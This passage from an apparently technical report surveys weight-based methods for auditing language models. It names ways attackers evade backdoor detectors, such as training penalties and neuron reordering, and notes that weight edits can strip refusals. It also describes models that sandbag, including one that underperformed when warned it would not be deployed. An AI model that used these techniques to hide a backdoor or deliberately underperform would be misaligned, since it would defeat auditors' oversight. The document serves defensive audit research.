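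4. Calculate z = (s − μ)/σ for each token, discard punctuation and fragments, and report the token with the highest z.

Step 3 is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data. If a token scores 12 in the suspect model and averages 12 in the harmless models, its z is 0. Another token that scores 8 in the suspect model, but averages 5 in the harmless models with a standard deviation of 0.5, has a z of 6 and is much more suspicious.

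The scan found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. But when Khilar penalised high scores during training to hide the backdoor, the scan missed the trigger in all eight models tested, although every backdoor still worked.

An auditor who uses several kinds of comparison is harder to fool. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) found that its best weight-based method put a word naming the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Attackers could defeat methods based on outputs or activations by training the model not to favour the backdoor's words on ordinary prompts. This training did not affect the weight-based methods, but reordering the neurons inside layers defeated them, because subtracting one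 model's weights from the other's then compares unrelated weights. Reordering leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and did not fool the output and activation methods.

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2019, tested backdoor detectors on thousands of models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis is fast but much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach but took more computation. Detectors also raised false alarms on models that simply made mistakes.

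Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the scanner tries to make the model repeat memorised training examples that contain the backdoor trigger. It then ranks the repeated strings by their effect on attention and output probabilities. The scan needs only forward passes, so a remote service that returned attention and next-token scores could support it.

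The scanner may miss triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor.

Having the full weights does not guarantee that an auditor will find a backdoor. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient search. The proofs may not apply to an attacker who only fine-tunes a model on poisoned data, because an auditor may be able to recover a trigger that a model can learn through ordinary training.

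### Removing a behaviour by editing weights

An auditor can test an explanation of a behaviour by changing the weights thought to cause it. In the toy network, lowering the output weight for "yes" from 3 to 1 makes "yes" and "no" equally likely. In a large model, many weights can contribute to the same behaviour, so the effects of such edits are harder to predict.

After Khilar's backdoor scan found the trigger, Khilar restored every weight the scan had examined to its original value, but the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. The scan had found a trace of the trigger in those weights, but the backdoor did not depend on them. Reese and colleagues report that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's ordinary performance is still unsolved.

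People can also edit a model to remove its refusals. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails in open-weight models edited this way. An auditor might do this to measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. CAISI did not do so for GLM-5.2.

The developer could apply the edit to a temporary copy of the model, let the auditor send prompts to it and then delete it, so the auditor does not need a copy of the weights. Activation steering can reproduce some edits exactly. For example, editing a matrix so that its output has no component in a certain direction has the same effect as removing that component from the output on every forward pass.

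### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is the set of connected parts that a model uses to produce a particular behaviour. To trace one, researchers look for features that become active when the model produces the behaviour, then switch them off or on to see whether the behaviour changes.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on many layers and components, then compared triggered prompts with ordinary prompts and translation requests. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain features in the residual stream could suppress the switch, and some features could cause it without the trigger. The researchers concluded that separate features detected the trigger, carried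 the signal through the model and tracked the new language.

An auditor who could only read activations might have mistaken the detecting features for the cause. Finding the cause required write access too. SAE training has to run beside the model, but the finished circuit is small. A map of 1,000 connections at 12 bytes each takes 12 kilobytes.

### Adding noise to expose sandbagging

Random changes to a model's weights normally make it worse. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that a sandbagging model might improve instead, because noise could disrupt the sandbagging before it damaged the ability underneath. They added random numbers to the weights, increased their size in 100 steps, and repeated the process with five sets of random numbers. They then calculated

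φ = m/b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it.

In models with about 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, adding noise raised the scores of honest versions by at most 14 percent and those of sandbagging versions by at least 18 percent, with one sandbagging version scoring ten times higher. In one experiment, Mistral Large was given a note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved only two-thirds of 30 problems, but two versions with added noise solved all 30.

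The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. An honest model that scores 90 percent can raise its score by at most 11 percent, while a sandbagging model that scores 10 percent can raise its score tenfold. A better control would be an honest model that is weak at the task.

The method also worked much less well on the trained sandbaggers in the auditing game. Noise typically doubled the scores of models that had only been instructed to underperform. In the game, Taylor and colleagues found that it raised scores by an average of 9.4 percent on tasks where the models sandbagged and 3.8 percent on tasks where they did not. Results for individual tasks overlapped too much between the two groups to identify a sandbagger reliably.

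Testing with noise is also expensive on long tasks. The full procedure takes 500 noisy runs. If each run were one attempt at a simulated network attack with UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the runs could use 50 billion tokens in total, which would cost $500,000 at $10 per million.

### Reading, changing and owning weights

Papers often describe a method as needing "weight access" without saying whether the auditor must read the weights, change them or own a copy. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes noise injection this way. But Tice and colleagues define the access they need as permission to change the weights without seeing them. They also added noise through LoRA adapters, which a training service could support. The auditor would send only the size of the noise and a random seed.

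*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) makes a similar claim about methods that transfer internal states from one run to another. These methods need access to the residual stream or the attention cache, which stores results from earlier tokens. Someone working alone can get that access most easily by downloading the weights, but NDIF and vLLM-Lens already let outsiders read and change the residual stream of a model on someone else's server.

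| Method | What the program does to the model | Where it could run without giving the auditor a copy | Smallest useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | reads two sets of weights | enclave or on site | warnings about particular prompts |
| Scanning weights for a trigger | reads the weights | enclave or on site | five tokens, or about 10 bytes |
| Searching for memorised triggers | samples text; reads scores and attention | remote activation service, enclave or on site | a list of candidate triggers |
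| Editing weights | changes chosen weights | extended training service, enclave or on site | replies |
| Tracing a circuit | reads and writes activations; trains SAEs | enclave that runs the auditor's code, or on site | 12 KB for 1,000 connections |
| Adding noise | changes weights without reading them | extended training service, enclave or on site | test scores |

None of these methods requires the auditor to own the weights. TrojAI has shown that this can work for programs that read weights. Researchers packed their detectors into sealed software containers, and NIST ran them on secret test models of up to 9 billion parameters. NIST did not check the code. It ran each container in a separate virtual machine with no network connection, so the container could read the weights but not send them anywhere.

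NIST wanted to keep the test answers secret, and it returned logs and charts to the researchers along with their scores. A developer with valuable weights would need stricter limits, because a detector could write weights into a log. Limiting the output to five tokens would prevent most of that leakage without anyone reviewing the code.

### What a copy still adds

Replication is the strongest reason to give outsiders a copy of the weights. People who distrust both the developer and the chip's maker have no reason to believe an enclave's results. A cryptographic proof could help, but current proofs suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigations. With a copy, a second auditor could repeat the whole audit on independent hardware. Charnock and colleagues add that replication requires lasting access to the same model, even after newer versions replace it. An outside copy remains available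 after the developer retires the hosted model.

Some audit results are as revealing as the weights. If a developer fine-tunes a public model in secret, anyone who gets the full weight difference can add it to the public weights and recover the secret model. An auditor who wants to publish an altered model for others to study has to release its weights. An auditor who only needs a conclusion can leave the weight difference or the altered model in the enclave or on the developer's premises.

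Custom low-level code is difficult to run in an enclave. An auditor might rewrite the instructions that control the GPU, for example to record activations while slowing the model less than vLLM-Lens does. The system in the Gemini pilot checks that hidden code uses only approved functions, but this kind of code replaces those functions. Enclaves may also block the GPU's debugging tools. An isolated machine on site could allow both the custom code and the debugging tools.

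Restricting output can hinder exploratory research more than requiring approval for code, because researchers looking for something unknown need to see many intermediate results. TrojAI's contestants had to submit a container, wait up to ten minutes for the system to detect it, and then wait for the results page to update. This process is tolerable for testing a finished detector but very slow when each result suggests the next experiment. An auditor working on site can see results immediately and take away only a short summary. Giving researchers a copy of the weights is easier to justify when many of them want to explore a model for months, because few developers would want to host them that long.

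Long studies with repeated retraining raise a similar problem. Thirty days on the 114 GPUs needed to fully fine-tune a trillion-parameter model would cost about $246,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, and owning the weights would not reduce that. Owning them would protect the study if the developer withdrew access halfway through, but a contract guaranteeing access for a fixed period could do the same.

Checks of the secure environment itself rarely need secret weights. To find out whether an enclave returns the correct activations, an auditor can run an open model both in the enclave and on another machine and compare the results. This would not catch an environment that returns correct results for open models but alters them for the secret one. To rule that out directly, someone other than the developer, such as a trusted third party acting for the auditor, would have to run a second copy of the secret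 model.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The main argument against handing over weights is that a leak can't be undone. As the Combating Terrorism Center points out, nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. An auditor's copy would be private, but anyone who stole it could publish it. The developer would also find it hard to confirm that the auditor had deleted every copy after the audit. For the most dangerous models, few of the benefits described above seem large enough to justify that risk.

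Open models also offer a safer way to develop audit methods. Researchers can train backdoored and sandbagging versions, run any code and publish everything. A developer can then let auditors run the finished tools on a proprietary model in a secure environment.

A tool that works on one model may fail on a very similar one. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to sandbag by failing mathematics problems when the prompt mentioned an external audit. They repeated the training with different random starting points. For each of the five resulting models, they tested whether probes trained on the other four would work on it. The probes met the researchers' standard on only 1 of 5 models, or 2 of 5 after they added more varied honest examples. One of the five models had not learned to sandbag,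 but that does not explain the other failures.

Their other probes were trained to distinguish sandbagging models from the original model, and in one test they did so perfectly. But they also flagged 99 percent of examples from harmless fine-tuned models, so they had learned to detect fine-tuning rather than sandbagging. An auditor with only the original model and one sandbagging model could easily have missed this.

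Model size may be an even larger barrier. Khilar reports that another weight-based detector fell from perfect accuracy on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to an AUROC of 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Khilar also makes no claims for Khilar's own scan on models much above a billion parameters. Success on models this small is weak evidence that a method will work on a proprietary model hundreds of times larger. Positive controls on copies of the proprietary model, as suggested earlier for fine-tuning, would be better evidence, especially if the method were also tested on copies with harmless changes.
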